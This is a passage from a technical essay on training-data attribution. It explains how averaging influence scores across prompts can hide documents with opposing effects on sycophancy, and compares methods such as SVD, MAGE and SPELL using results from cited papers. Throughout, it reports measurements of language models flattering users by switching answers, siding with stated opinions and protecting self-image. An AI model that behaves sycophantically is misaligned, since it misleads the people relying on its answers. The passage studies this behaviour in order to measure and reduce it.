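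The evidence on flattery points the other way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* follows three open models through training and measures how often they switch under pressure, how often they side with the user's stated opinion, and how far they protect the user's self-image when giving personal advice. In all three models, switching was less common after instruction fine-tuning than in the base model, while the other two kinds of flattery were more common. OLMo 3's rates went from 78.4% to 60.5% for switching, from 71.6% to 79.6% for opinions and from 52.9% to 83.9% for self-image. The mean of the three rose by 7 points, and the cancellation ratio of the three changes is 0.37. Some of this may be an artifact, because the base models often gave malformed answers and received their questions in a different format.

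Comparing two later stages avoids that problem. The self-image test includes 2,000 online posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. After preference training, OLMo 3 offered these people emotional validation more often (87.6% of replies, up from 74.0%) and avoided direct guidance more often (83.9%, up from 65.8%), but it accepted their account of the situation less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%). The paper's summary score averages four of the seven self-image measures and leaves out acceptance of the person's account, so it rises by 4 points. Averaging all seven would give a rise of 1.2 points.

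### Evidence from neighboring experiments

The most direct evidence for the matrix would be a training document that raises a disposition on some prompts and lowers it on others, with both effects confirmed by retraining. No such published case seems to be well known. The closest work measures influence on classes of images or text instead of on prompts for one disposition. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives each training example one influence score per class, where a positive score means the example helps the classifier on that class. Some examples help every class, some harm every class, and the rest help some classes and harm others.

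Nahin and colleagues also point out that two examples with mixed signs can be useful together. In an invented case, one example scores 5 on the first class and −1 on the second, another scores −1 and 5, and together they score 4 on both. No such combination is available when every example lies near the line where one class gains exactly what the other loses. Document B, at (6, −6), lies on that line. Opposing signs are less surprising between classes than between prompts for one disposition, though, because a classifier that becomes more likely to answer "cat" will call fewer animals dogs.

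Experiments that push a model's activations along a sycophancy direction come closer to measuring a single disposition, but they test an intervention on the finished model and don't produce an influence matrix. On the 20 open-ended prompts in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the strongest positive push raised SmolLM3 3B's sycophancy by an average of 26.5 points out of 100, with increases on 14 prompts and decreases on none. OLMo 3's sycophancy rose by an average of only 0.8 points, with increases on nine prompts and decreases on four. Based on the standard error, OLMo 3's changes had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the squared mean is less than 1% of the mean square.

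In OLMo 3, three random directions of comparable strength, added at a nearby layer, also had mixed effects. The first raised sycophancy on five prompts and lowered it on seven, the second raised it on five and lowered it on five, and the third raised it on two and lowered it on nine. The sycophancy direction's nine rises and four falls could therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any way, so they don't show that the direction itself has two opposing effects.

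SmolLM3 gives a clearer example of opposing effects, because the paper offers an explanation for them. The push that raised sycophancy on the open-ended prompts lowered it on 300 multiple-choice items, where the mean probability of the flattering answer fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The push moved the model toward the answer "Agree", but on 100 of those items the flattering answer was to disagree. Agreeing was flattering on the open-ended prompts because they all ended by asking for agreement. A training document that taught a model to agree more readily might have the same two effects and look much like B, but the paper did not test individual documents.

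Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, compared averages with separate results for a different purpose. They studied how fine-tuning on false facts can make a model misbehave in general, and they had a model write two sets of training answers for each false fact. For one set, they told it to assert the fact without ever admitting it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the fact was true. They then measured how strongly each set activated eight trait directions in the model before fine-tuning. These measurements are projections of training data onto directions, not influences on behavior.

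Averaged over seven facts, the first set scored significantly higher for sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took each fact separately, the difference in sycophancy was significant for all seven, but the difference in dishonesty was significant for only four and the difference in manipulativeness for three. All three differences were positive for every fact, so no opposing effects cancelled in the average, and averaging made the estimates more precise. But the average doesn't show that each fact had all three effects, since for several facts the data are compatible with no difference in dishonesty or manipulativeness.

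Another of their results shows that pooling can hide a pattern even when no effects oppose each other. They built training sets on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, each at five levels of wrongness. Within each subject, the dishonesty score rose with wrongness (median rank correlation 0.80), and more wrongness generally led to more misaligned models. Across all 20 training sets, however, the correlation between the dishonesty score and misalignment was only 0.05, because the subjects started from different levels of measured dishonesty.

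Their paper does contain one pair of opposite results. A model fine-tuned to deny that Britain had left the European Union scored 0.042 on a test of compliance with harmful requests, compared with 0.020 for a model fine-tuned on the truth. For a false claim about German cannabis law, the scores were 0.018 and 0.038. Averaged over the two claims, the difference is 0.001. But all four scores are close to the bottom of the scale, and each model comes from a single training run, so the opposite results could easily be chance.

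### If only the rate matters

The average influence is enough for a reader who wants only the overall rate, as long as the set of prompts is fixed and the change to the data is small. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, allows for influence on an entire test distribution as well as on a single prediction, and this reader needs only the former.

The reply is weaker when the benchmark is a proxy for something else. Developers measure flattery because they want the model to flatter less in use, where people make a different mix of requests. Confirming a false medical belief is also worse than overpraising a poem, so a developer might reject a change that lowered the overall rate of flattery but made the model confirm more false medical beliefs. A weighted average can account for both concerns in a single run if the weights are known beforehand, but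 each new set of weights needs another run. A researcher who has stored the matrix can calculate any weighted average from it without using the model again.

Separate averages for feedback and disputes would also reveal B's two effects, and would take two runs instead of four. But this works only if the researcher already suspects that feedback and disputes differ. Suppose the researcher instead divides the prompts by topic, with P1 and P3 about cooking and P2 and P4 about history. Document B then has an average influence of zero on both topics, and the researcher would reasonably conclude that it has nothing to do with flattery.

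## Whether per-prompt differences are real or estimation error

Document B's influences of 6, 6, −6 and −6 in the invented example are exact, but in practice influences have to be estimated. Suppose a method scores document E, which affects nothing, with a random error on every prompt. E's column will contain both positive and negative entries. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, E's cancellation ratio will be around 1/√k for k prompts, or 0.1 for 100 prompts, so E will seem to have strongly opposing effects.

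If a document's estimated effect on a behavior is positive for some prompts and negative for others, the document may really raise the behavior on some and lower it on others, and averaging over prompts loses that information. It is also possible that the document has no effect and the signs differ only because of estimation error, which averaging reduces.

Even a clean division between kinds of prompt will sometimes arise by chance in a large corpus. If the errors have standard deviation σ and there are 50 feedback prompts and 50 disputes, the difference between a document's two group means has a standard error of 0.2σ. For a document chosen in advance, a difference of 4.9 standard errors would be overwhelming evidence. But among a million documents with no effect, about one will have a difference that large, and about 50,000 will pass the usual 5% test. The problem gets worse if the researcher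 divides the prompts after looking at the document's column, because sorting them by sign always produces a perfect split.

### Two estimates of the same column

A second estimate of the column can separate real variation from noise. For prompt p, write the two estimates as

Xₚ = Yₚ + eₚ and X′ₚ = Yₚ + e′ₚ

where Yₚ is the document's true influence and eₚ and e′ₚ are errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true influences, then over prompts

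variance of X = variance of Y + variance of e

covariance of X and X′ = variance of Y

True differences between prompts appear in both estimates, but the errors don't repeat, so only the true differences contribute to the covariance.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Second estimate | 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each estimate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9, and their covariance is (15 − 3 + 3 + 9)/4 = 6. The true influences therefore have a variance of about 6, so two thirds of the observed variance is real and one third is error. Averaging the two estimates halves the error variance from 3 to 1.5 and raises the real share to 6/7.5, or 80%.

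Four prompts are far too few in practice to estimate this covariance reliably. If the data were normally distributed, the standard error would be about 6.2 with four prompts, as large as the covariance itself, and about 1.1 with 100 prompts.

Real variation across prompts also doesn't imply that the influence changes sign. Suppose a column has these variances but a mean of 6. If the influences follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the true influences are negative, but more than 2% of the estimates are. At least two thirds of the negative estimates therefore belong to prompts on which the document actually raises the behavior. The standard correction moves each estimate a third of the way toward the mean, because a third of the estimates' variance is error. This changes an estimate of −1.5 to 1, which removes the apparent reversal.

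Having two estimates also helps when searching a large corpus. A researcher can select documents with the first and measure them with the second. If a document looked split only by chance, the second estimate will on average show no split.

### Errors that repeat

The calculation fails if both estimates contain the same error. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that the usual approximations of the curvature matrix have errors that would remain even with unlimited data. Two estimates that use the same approximation share those errors, and the covariance includes them as if they were real differences. If shared error had a variance of 4 in the case above, the true influences would have a variance of only 2.

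A second estimate is more informative if it comes from a different method. Kreer and colleagues randomly perturb the trained parameters many times, record the document's loss and the prompt's measurement each time, and use the negative covariance of the two as the influence estimate. This avoids inverting the curvature matrix. For an image classifier, the most influential training images were similar or identical under this method and a standard one. But the two methods aren't fully independent, because both cover only models close to the trained one.

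Even small implementation choices can change how a method ranks training sentences. *Under the Influence* compares three ways of applying the same kind of curvature approximation to one model, using 16 pairs of test sentences for each grammatical phenomenon. Two of them ranked training sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The third simplifies the prompt gradients to save memory, and its correlations with the others ranged from 0.20 to 0.75. It was still at most six percentage points worse than the best of the three at finding relevant sentences, so two methods can have similar overall success and disagree on individual scores.

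In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues ran a check much like the two-estimate test. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. To estimate one record's influence on another, they took the average loss on the second record for models trained without the first and subtracted the average for models trained with it. They divided the 1,000 models into separate batches and compared the batches' estimates of each record's influence on itself. The differences were negligible when each batch contained 500 models.

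A record's influence on itself is usually the largest entry in its row, though, so it is the easiest to estimate. It averaged 1.41 for records without near-duplicates. The estimate of another record's influence on the same target compares models trained with and without that other record, and by chance these two groups will also differ in how many of their models were trained on the target. If the effects of records add up, this difference alone gives the estimate an error with a standard deviation of about 1.41/√1000, or 0.045. The largest of 1,499 such errors would typically be about 0.15, which is roughly the size of the second-largest entry in these rows, about a ninth of the largest. Chance could therefore account for most of the entries off the diagonal, even though the estimates on the diagonal are excellent.

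### Accurate rows from exact metagradients

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that individual rows can be right. With 1% of the data removed, their mean LDS was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on TinyStories. These means could hide some bad rows, most likely among prompts on which every document has little influence. But in the quarter of prompts whose rows were smallest overall, the mean LDS was still 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on TinyStories, compared with 0.92 and 1.00 in the quarter whose rows were largest.

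The squared correlation is roughly the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is about 77% for the weakest CIFAR-10 rows and 96% for the weakest TinyStories rows. Noise around zero could not predict the results of retraining this well, so small influences are not necessarily unreliable.

These were favorable conditions. The image classifier had only 10 million parameters, and the language model and its fine-tuning data were small too. Each measurement was the loss on one image label or on a single token, a word or word fragment, after a passage of text. This is fairly similar to a multiple-choice test of flattery with one-letter answers, but not to a long reply to a request for advice. Chen and colleagues also kept all training randomness the same when they retrained. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over ten seeds, but in each test the retrained models used the same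 seed as the metagradients.

A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that an approximate method gets the signs right. All the random subsets in a test have the same number of documents, s, so if a method adds the same error c to every entry in a row, each predicted change shifts by −sc and the subsets stay in the same order. The row can have a perfect LDS even if every document with a true influence between −c and 0 has the wrong sign. Doubling every entry in the row would also leave the LDS unchanged, although it would change the variance of each column. Exact metagradients don't have these problems, apart from numerical error, because they calculate the slope itself.

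### Recovering text that is known to matter

*Under the Influence* tests whether influence scores identify text that a model demonstrably needed. For each of four grammatical phenomena, the researchers trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain the phenomenon. The corpora had between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested both models on pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and kept the pairs that only the model trained on the full corpus got right. They then drew five million training sentences and scored each by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one.

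In most combinations of phenomenon, method and corpus size, sentences containing the phenomenon scored higher on average than the rest. The exceptions involved reflexives such as "himself" under two of the three methods and, under one method, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation.

Results for individual pairs varied much more. The researchers measured what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each pair contained the phenomenon. With the best method and the largest corpus, the share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", at most 51% for word order in questions and for words that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives. In a similar test of factual knowledge, the share of the top ten that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, was at most 35% for a model trained on a general corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. The method that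 ignores curvature was consistently the weakest.

A low share doesn't necessarily mean the scores were wrong. Most of the other high-scoring grammar examples were related in some way, and a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might well help a model learn to use "himself". But some errors were systematic. On Wikipedia facts, 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame rescaling gradients to unit length, which favors very short texts. A second estimate with the same rescaling would repeat this error. The rescaling would distort the ranking of documents but couldn't reverse the sign of a score, because it multiplies all the scores in a document's column by the same positive number.

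One result does look like a real reversal. Removing the supporting sentences for many facts lowered overall accuracy on facts by about three to four points, yet the filtered models got some facts right that the full models had got wrong. The researchers suggest that without text about Warsaw, a model is less likely to give it as the capital of other countries, so it can answer Prague for the Czech Republic. If so, sentences about Warsaw help on one question about capitals and hurt on another. But the full and filtered models also saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once, so some answers would probably have changed even without filtering.

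### Variation between training runs

Changing only the order of the training data can change influence scores. *f-INE* (2025) describes training a small network twice on handwritten digits, with only two images in a different order. Three common attribution methods gave inconsistent scores for the two runs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that scores are extremely sensitive to the random initial parameters, even when the data order stays the same.

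Brazilek and colleagues show that checks within a single run don't catch this. All ten of their runs passed validation with a rank correlation of 1.00, but the most influential Wikipedia edits still differed between training orders. They therefore singled out an edit only if it ranked in the top ten in at least three of the five orders. They name five such edits, including one that did so in four orders. If the 118 edits had been ranked at random each time, about 0.6 of them would be expected to qualify. The ranking is therefore partly stable, though one of the five could easily have qualified by chance.

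The group result varied less across the five orders, with the difference in mean influence between the edits and the control passages ranging from 0.0028 to 0.0039. Each of these scores was an average over 80 questions, so scores for individual questions would probably vary more.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes this variation part of the definition of influence. Training on the same data with different seeds produces a distribution of models, and a document's influence is how removing it changes that distribution, whether in its mean, its variance or its whole shape. For example, a document could raise flattery on a prompt in half of all runs and lower it in the other half. Averaging over seeds can therefore hide opposing effects, just as averaging over prompts can.

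Fixing the seed only partly solves the problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that removing even one document can move later documents into different batches, and that small differences during training can grow and produce a very different model. Chen and colleagues kept every other document in place by giving removed documents a weight of zero. A developer who deletes a document and retrains in the ordinary way may get a different result than they did.

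Researchers disagree somewhat about whether classical influence functions can predict the typical result over many seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the slope through a training run approaches the classical formula, except along directions in which the loss is flat. In their experiments, influence functions also predicted the distribution of results better than the result for a fixed seed. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that influence functions match the average over runs only under oversimplified conditions that real training often violates. Repeating the estimate on several runs is safer than relying on either argument.

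The two-estimate test can measure the variation between runs directly. Suppose a column again has a variance of 9. Two estimates from the same run, with independent errors, have a covariance of 8, and estimates from runs with different seeds have a covariance of 6. Then 6 of the 9 units of variance come from the document's typical effects, 2 from effects specific to the run, and 1 from estimation error. Only the first 6 units are evidence about what the document would do in a new training run.

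### Prompts that share a template

Even accurate estimates can mislead if the prompts are too similar. Suppose all 50 disputes have the form "I'm sure that X. Am I right?", with a different false claim for X. A document that teaches the model to answer "Am I right?" with a correction may have a negative influence on all 50. This would be good evidence about the document's effect on prompts with this wording, but only weak evidence about its effect on disputes in general. The two-estimate test can't detect this problem, because the effect is real and appears in both estimates.

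If the influences on any two of k prompts have correlation ρ, the prompts are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 50 prompts from one template are worth about two. If the same 50 prompts came from ten unrelated templates with five prompts each, they would be worth about 17. The same caution applies to the 300 flattery questions in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, each of which appears in two answer orders. They provide at most 300 independent prompts, not 600. The test of factual knowledge in *Under the Influence* is stricter, since it phrases each fact in three ways and counts the fact as learned only if the model gets all three right.

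### Evidence for a sign reversal

Anyone who claims to have found a document like B should report its mean influence on each group of prompts, with standard errors that treat templates, not individual prompts, as the independent units. A reversal requires one mean to be clearly above zero and the other clearly below it. A significant difference between the two means isn't enough, because document C also has different effects on feedback and disputes but never lowers flattery.

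The report should also give the covariance between estimates from different training seeds and the number of documents and prompt groupings the researcher searched. If the researcher used the same estimate to find the document and to measure its effects, the measured effects are probably exaggerated.

The last requirement is to retrain the model with and without the document, on several seeds, and measure its behavior on both groups of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the standard deviation between runs, at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 63 independent runs with the document and 63 without it. If the effect is a twentieth of that standard deviation, each group needs about 6,300 runs. The effect of one document among thousands will often be at least that small. A practical test would therefore use one set of estimates to choose many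 documents with the same pattern, then remove them all together. A positive result would confirm the reversal for the set, but not for each document in it.

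## Whether a few patterns account for the influence matrix

The table in the invented example has 20 entries, but two patterns over its four prompts are enough to rebuild it. The common pattern, (1, 1, 1, 1), has the same sign for every prompt. The contrast pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1), is positive for the feedback prompts and negative for the disputes. Each document has one score per pattern.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
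|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pattern | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Contrast pattern | 0 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

A document's influence on a feedback prompt is its common score plus its contrast score, and its influence on a dispute prompt is its common score minus its contrast score. Document C, for example, has an influence of 2 + 2 = 4 on feedback prompts and 2 − 2 = 0 on dispute prompts. The common scores are the average influences, so averaging leaves out the contrast scores.

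If a few patterns also accounted for real influence matrices, a researcher could report a few scores per document instead of one score or several hundred.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition finds such patterns in any table. A pattern over prompts is a list u with one number per prompt, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Multiplying each row of Y by its prompt's number in u and adding the results gives one combined list of document scores, uᵀY. The sum of the squared entries in this list is the energy that the pattern captures. The first pattern, u₁, is the one that captures the most. The method then subtracts the contribution of u₁ from the table and searches the remainder in the same way, until nothing is left. The result is a sum:

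Y = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a combined list of document scores, rescaled so that the squares of its entries also add up to 1. Each singular value σ is the strength of the pair, and σ² is its energy. The prompt patterns are all at right angles to one another, and so are the document patterns. Keeping the first r terms loses no more energy than any other approximation with r patterns.

The example is small enough to check by hand. The patterns depend only on the dot products between rows, which form the matrix YYᵀ. Each prompt's row has a dot product of 56 with itself and with the row of the other prompt of the same kind, and −32 with the rows of the other kind. Multiplying this matrix by the contrast pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) scales the pattern by 56 + 56 + 32 + 32 = 176. Multiplying it by the common pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) scales that pattern by 56 + 56 − 32 − 32 = 48. These factors are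 the energies, and they add up to the table's total of 224. The contrast pattern holds 79% of it and the common pattern holds 21%.

Singular value decomposition selects patterns by energy, regardless of what they mean. The patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with the feedback row and the dispute row as their document scores, rebuild the table as well as the singular patterns do. Someone who thinks the model has two separate tendencies might find them more natural. The decomposition doesn't produce them because their document scores are not at right angles. A singular pattern is therefore a summary of the table and need not correspond to any single mechanism in the model.

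### When averaging is harmless

Averaging is the same as combining the rows with the common pattern, apart from a constant factor. The energy it keeps is

σ₁² c₁² + σ₂² c₂² + …

where c is the cosine of the angle between each pattern and the common pattern. In the example, c² is 0 for the contrast and 1 for the common pattern itself, so averaging deletes the largest pattern in the table.

Averaging is harmless when the table has one pattern and all the pattern's entries have the same sign. Every document's column is then a multiple of the same list, so ranking documents by their average gives the same order as ranking them by their influence on any one prompt. This holds even when the entries differ in size. If the pattern is proportional to (3, 3, 1, 1), a document with influences of 6, 6, 2 and 2 has an average of 4, which is too low for feedback and too high for disputes. But the average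 is wrong by the same factors for every document, so four multipliers, one per prompt, are enough to recover the whole table from the averages.

If the only pattern is proportional to (3, 3, −1, −1), the average still ranks the documents correctly for feedback but in reverse for disputes. If the only pattern's entries instead add up to zero, every document has an average influence of zero.

With two or more patterns, the ranking of documents may differ between prompts, and then no single list of scores can be right for every prompt. One list per pattern is still enough to recover each prompt's ranking. The two scores in the example also give the result for any mix of prompts. If a share f of the prompts ask for feedback, a document's score is its common score plus (2f − 1) times its contrast score. With 75% feedback, document B scores 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, the same value that reweighting the prompts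 gave earlier.

The signs in the contrast pattern also separate feedback prompts from disputes without the researcher having to label the prompts first. Dividing the prompts by topic hid document B's effects completely, because each topic contained one feedback prompt and one dispute.

### Reasons to expect few patterns

In Chen and colleagues' factorization of the matrix, Y = VᵀJ, if one prompt's gradient is a combination of other prompts' gradients, its row in Y is the same combination of their rows. Y therefore can't have more patterns than the prompt gradients have independent directions. In the example, the four prompts have only two different gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the table has at most two patterns however many documents it covers. Prompts that all measure flattery could well have similar gradients.

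The strict limit is seldom useful, though. With a few hundred prompts and millions of parameters, no gradient has to be an exact combination of the others, so there will normally be as many patterns as prompts. A few patterns can still account for most of the matrix if the rest are small enough to ignore. Whether they are depends on J as well as V, because the documents may move the parameters mainly along directions in which the prompt gradients differ only a little. The example shows a mild case. The common and contrast patterns are equally strong in the prompt gradients, but the contrast is larger in Y because document B moves the parameters by (6, −6).

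A few patterns can account for the influence matrix only if prompts share training data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) analyzes questions that a model can answer only if it was trained on all of certain groups of data. If no two questions need the same group, the rank of the function that describes performance equals the number of questions. This is a different kind of rank from the influence matrix's, because the function covers every possible subset of the training groups. But the same is true of the matrix if no two prompts depend on the same document, because their rows don't overlap and each prompt needs its own pattern.

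Evidence from training documents is mixed. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) decomposed the gradients of 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter model into 500 "atoms", chosen so that each example uses only a few. An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the examples that use it most. Only five atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 457 had a coherence below 0.1. The five corresponded to formulaic tasks such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic. Some kinds of training example therefore push the model in a common direction, but the dataset as a whole didn't reduce to a few such directions.

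Some attribution software treats gradients as low-rank to save storage and time. *LoRIF* (2026) stores each document's gradient in each layer as a product of two thin factors, then compresses the whole collection with a truncated singular value decomposition. Both steps introduce errors, but the savings allow it to keep more detailed gradients and so match or exceed the accuracy of an earlier method. This result supports compressing gradients, but it doesn't show that different prompts depend on the same documents.

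### Measuring chosen combinations of prompts

Ilyas and Engstrom left the problem of computing influence for several test examples at once to future work. Chen and colleagues address it by asking how well B replays can estimate the influence matrix for k prompts when B is smaller than k. One replay can return any weighted combination of the matrix's rows, and the average is one such combination. Kowal and colleagues give a sum of losses over a test set as an example of a behavior to attribute, and that sum, like the average, weights every row equally. In the invented example, a second replay with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) would return the scores missing from the average.

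A combination of rows isn't yet an estimate of any one row. To get one, Chen and colleagues project each row onto the measured lists, which means finding the combination of those lists that comes closest to the row. Suppose a replay has returned a list s of document scores. The projection requires the dot product of s with the row for each prompt p, which is

Yₚ · s = vₚᵀ (J s)

The vector J s is the shift in the model's parameters when the document weights change in proportion to s. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so one more pass through training, this time forward, is enough for every prompt.

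In the example, let s be the average, (2, 0, 2, 2, 0). Adding up the documents' parameter shifts in these proportions gives

2 × (2, 2) + 2 × (4, 0) + 2 × (0, 4) = (12, 12)

The dot product of the parameter shift with the gradient for P1, (1, 0), is 12, and so is the dot product of s with itself, so the estimate for P1 is (12/12)s = s. The other three prompts get the same estimate. For the contrast scores, (0, 6, 2, −2, 0), the parameter shift is (44, −44) and the dot product of the list with itself is 44, so the coefficient is 1 for feedback and −1 for disputes. Adding the two estimates recovers the original table. In general, a new measurement overlaps with earlier ones, and the method first removes the overlap.

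The choice of combinations determines how much a few replays can recover. A single replay captures 21% of the example's energy if it measures the average, 66% if it measures the row for P1 and 79% if it measures the contrast. The singular patterns are the best choice, but finding them exactly would require computing the matrix, which the researcher is trying to avoid.

Chen and colleagues' first method, MAGE (Metagradient Approximation by Gram Eigendirections), uses the prompt gradients to choose which patterns to measure. It computes the dot products between all pairs of gradients, VᵀV, finds the patterns in that matrix in order of energy, and measures one with each replay. This works well if J roughly preserves the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them. In the example, the common and contrast patterns have equal energy, so MAGE might start with either one or a mixture of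 the two. Its second replay would complete the table in any case.

Their other method, SPELL (SPherical Estimation for the Linear datamodeling score at Low budgets), is designed to predict the results of retraining. It relies on an approximation for the LDS of a single prompt:

LDS ≈ length of the projected row / length of the full row

Here length is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Over many random subsets of documents, as in the LDS test, the sums of estimated influences and the sums of exact influences have the same correlation as the two rows. Because the entries in each row average close to zero, this correlation is nearly the cosine of the angle between the rows. For a projection, that cosine is the ratio above. The approximation also assumes that the exact influences predict retraining perfectly, and it replaces the rank correlation with an ordinary one.

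Because the ratio doesn't depend on the length of a row, a prompt on which every document has little influence counts as much as any other. SPELL therefore divides each row by its estimated length before choosing what to measure. The true lengths are unknown, so it uses the length of the part measured so far and updates it after every replay. It follows MAGE for the first tenth of the budget, or for ten replays if that is more. It also sets a minimum length, at the tenth percentile of the estimates, so that one row whose length is badly underestimated can't determine the next measurement.

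### How much 100 patterns keep

To test both methods, Chen and colleagues compared the estimates with exact matrices for their test images and text passages, which they call queries. They report error as the square root of the fraction of energy lost, so the fraction kept is 1 minus the squared error. For 500 queries, the best possible approximation with 100 patterns had an error of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, keeping about 98% of the energy, and 0.51 on TinyStories, keeping about 74%.

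The table below shows their other errors, converted in the same way, and the mean LDS with 1% of the training data removed. All rows except the last use 100 patterns or replays.

| | CIFAR-10 energy | CIFAR-10 LDS | TinyStories energy | TinyStories LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 100 patterns | 98% | 0.34 | 74% | 0.46 |
| MAGE | 97% | 0.34 | 72% | 0.43 |
| 100 random combinations | 90% | 0.36 | 56% | 0.45 |
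| 100 queries measured singly | 27% | 0.34 | 23% | 0.41 |
| SPELL | 38% | 0.45 | 47% | 0.55 |
| Best 100 patterns for rows of equal length | 40% | 0.52 | 41% | 0.61 |
| All 500 exact rows | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.995 |

MAGE comes close to the best possible result without access to the matrix, which suggests that the prompt gradients determine most of the large patterns. A simpler baseline supports this. It replaces the 500 prompt gradients with their best approximation in 100 directions, runs those directions through replay, and skips the projection. It kept about 97% of the energy on CIFAR-10 and 71% on TinyStories.

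However, the energy column is a poor predictor of the LDS column. On CIFAR-10, the best 100 patterns kept 98% of the energy, while exact rows for 100 of the 500 queries kept 27%, yet the patterns predicted the effects of retraining no better than the rows did. The patterns with the highest LDS kept only 40% of the energy.

### Long and short rows

This happens because energy weights each query by the squared length of its row, and the rows differ greatly in length. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the longest row was about 400 million times as long as the shortest, and the quarter of queries with the longest rows held 99.2% of the energy. Among 600 TinyStories queries, the longest row was about 25 million times as long as the shortest, and the top quarter held 77.1%. An approximation can therefore keep nearly all the energy by reproducing the longest rows, even if these have nothing in common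 with each other or with the rest.

With 500 replays for the 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, MAGE had an overall error of 0.0045, so it lost about 0.002% of the energy. Chen and colleagues then calculated each query's error relative to the length of its own row. The mean of these errors was 0.447, about a hundred times the overall error. The next table divides the queries into quarters by row length.

| CIFAR-10 queries | MAGE error | MAGE LDS | SPELL error | SPELL LDS |
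|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest rows | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Third quarter | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Longest rows | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Estimating zero for every document would give an error of 1. With 500 replays, MAGE reproduced the 500 longest rows almost perfectly but recovered little of the other 500. Giving each of the 500 longest rows its own replay would have worked about as well. The same happened on TinyStories with 300 replays for 600 queries, where MAGE's error was 0.89 for the quarter with the shortest rows and 0.01 for the quarter with the longest. The short rows do contain some signal, since exact versions of them predicted retraining well.

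So a few patterns can hold most of a matrix's energy without accounting for each prompt. *Commutator Memory* (2026) makes the same point about a much smaller table, with one row for each of six pairs of text domains. Two patterns hold 96.1% of its energy, but either unequal row lengths or real similarity between the rows could produce this result.

The rows differ in length partly because Chen and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, −log p. Its gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so it shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain of that answer. If the log-odds gradients are equally long, an image that the model classifies correctly with probability 0.999999 has a loss gradient 500,000 times shorter than one with probability 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that queries ranked by gradient length fell in almost the same order as queries ranked by row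 length (mean rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.996). They do not settle why the gradient lengths differ. If certainty is a large part of the reason, row lengths should vary less in a flattery test measured in log-odds.

A test measured in probabilities could still have this problem. Suppose again that the model in the invented example flatters half the time on feedback and 2% of the time in disputes. Converting the table to influence on probability multiplies the feedback rows by 0.25 and the dispute rows by 0.0196. The best single pattern then keeps 99.6% of the energy, because it reproduces the feedback rows almost exactly. For disputes, it gets the sign of document A's influence wrong, giving −0.022 instead of 0.039. It also gives document D almost no influence in disputes, although D raises flattery there more than any other document.

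### Row normalization

Dividing every row by its length removes the imbalance. All rows then have a length of 1, so the energy that a set of patterns keeps is the average, over prompts, of the share it keeps of each row. In the example with probabilities, this restores the original split of 79% for the contrast and 21% for the common pattern, which no longer looks negligible.

Row normalization improves predictions on real data, but 100 patterns are still not enough. For 500 queries, the best 100 patterns for normalized rows had a mean LDS of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on TinyStories. Dividing each score by the exact rows' score and squaring the ratio gives a rough estimate of the energy kept in a typical row, about 33% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on TinyStories.

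Chance alone would account for much of this. If 500 rows of equal length were exactly at right angles, 100 patterns would keep 20% of their energy. They would keep more if the rows were independent random numbers, because some rows would line up by accident. By the standard formula for random matrices, the best 100 patterns would keep about 23% with 50,000 training images and about 35% with 2,048 training passages. The normalized CIFAR-10 rows therefore share some structure, but the TinyStories rows may share little more than random rows would.

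Whether to normalize the rows depends on the question. A researcher measuring influence on a rate should average without normalizing, because short rows should count for little. But someone who wants to know whether the same documents drive flattery on every prompt should normalize, so that each prompt has equal weight. Normalization is safest when the influences are exact. When they are approximate, a short row may be mostly estimation error, and normalizing gives it as much weight as a well-measured row.

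### Patterns with less energy can still matter

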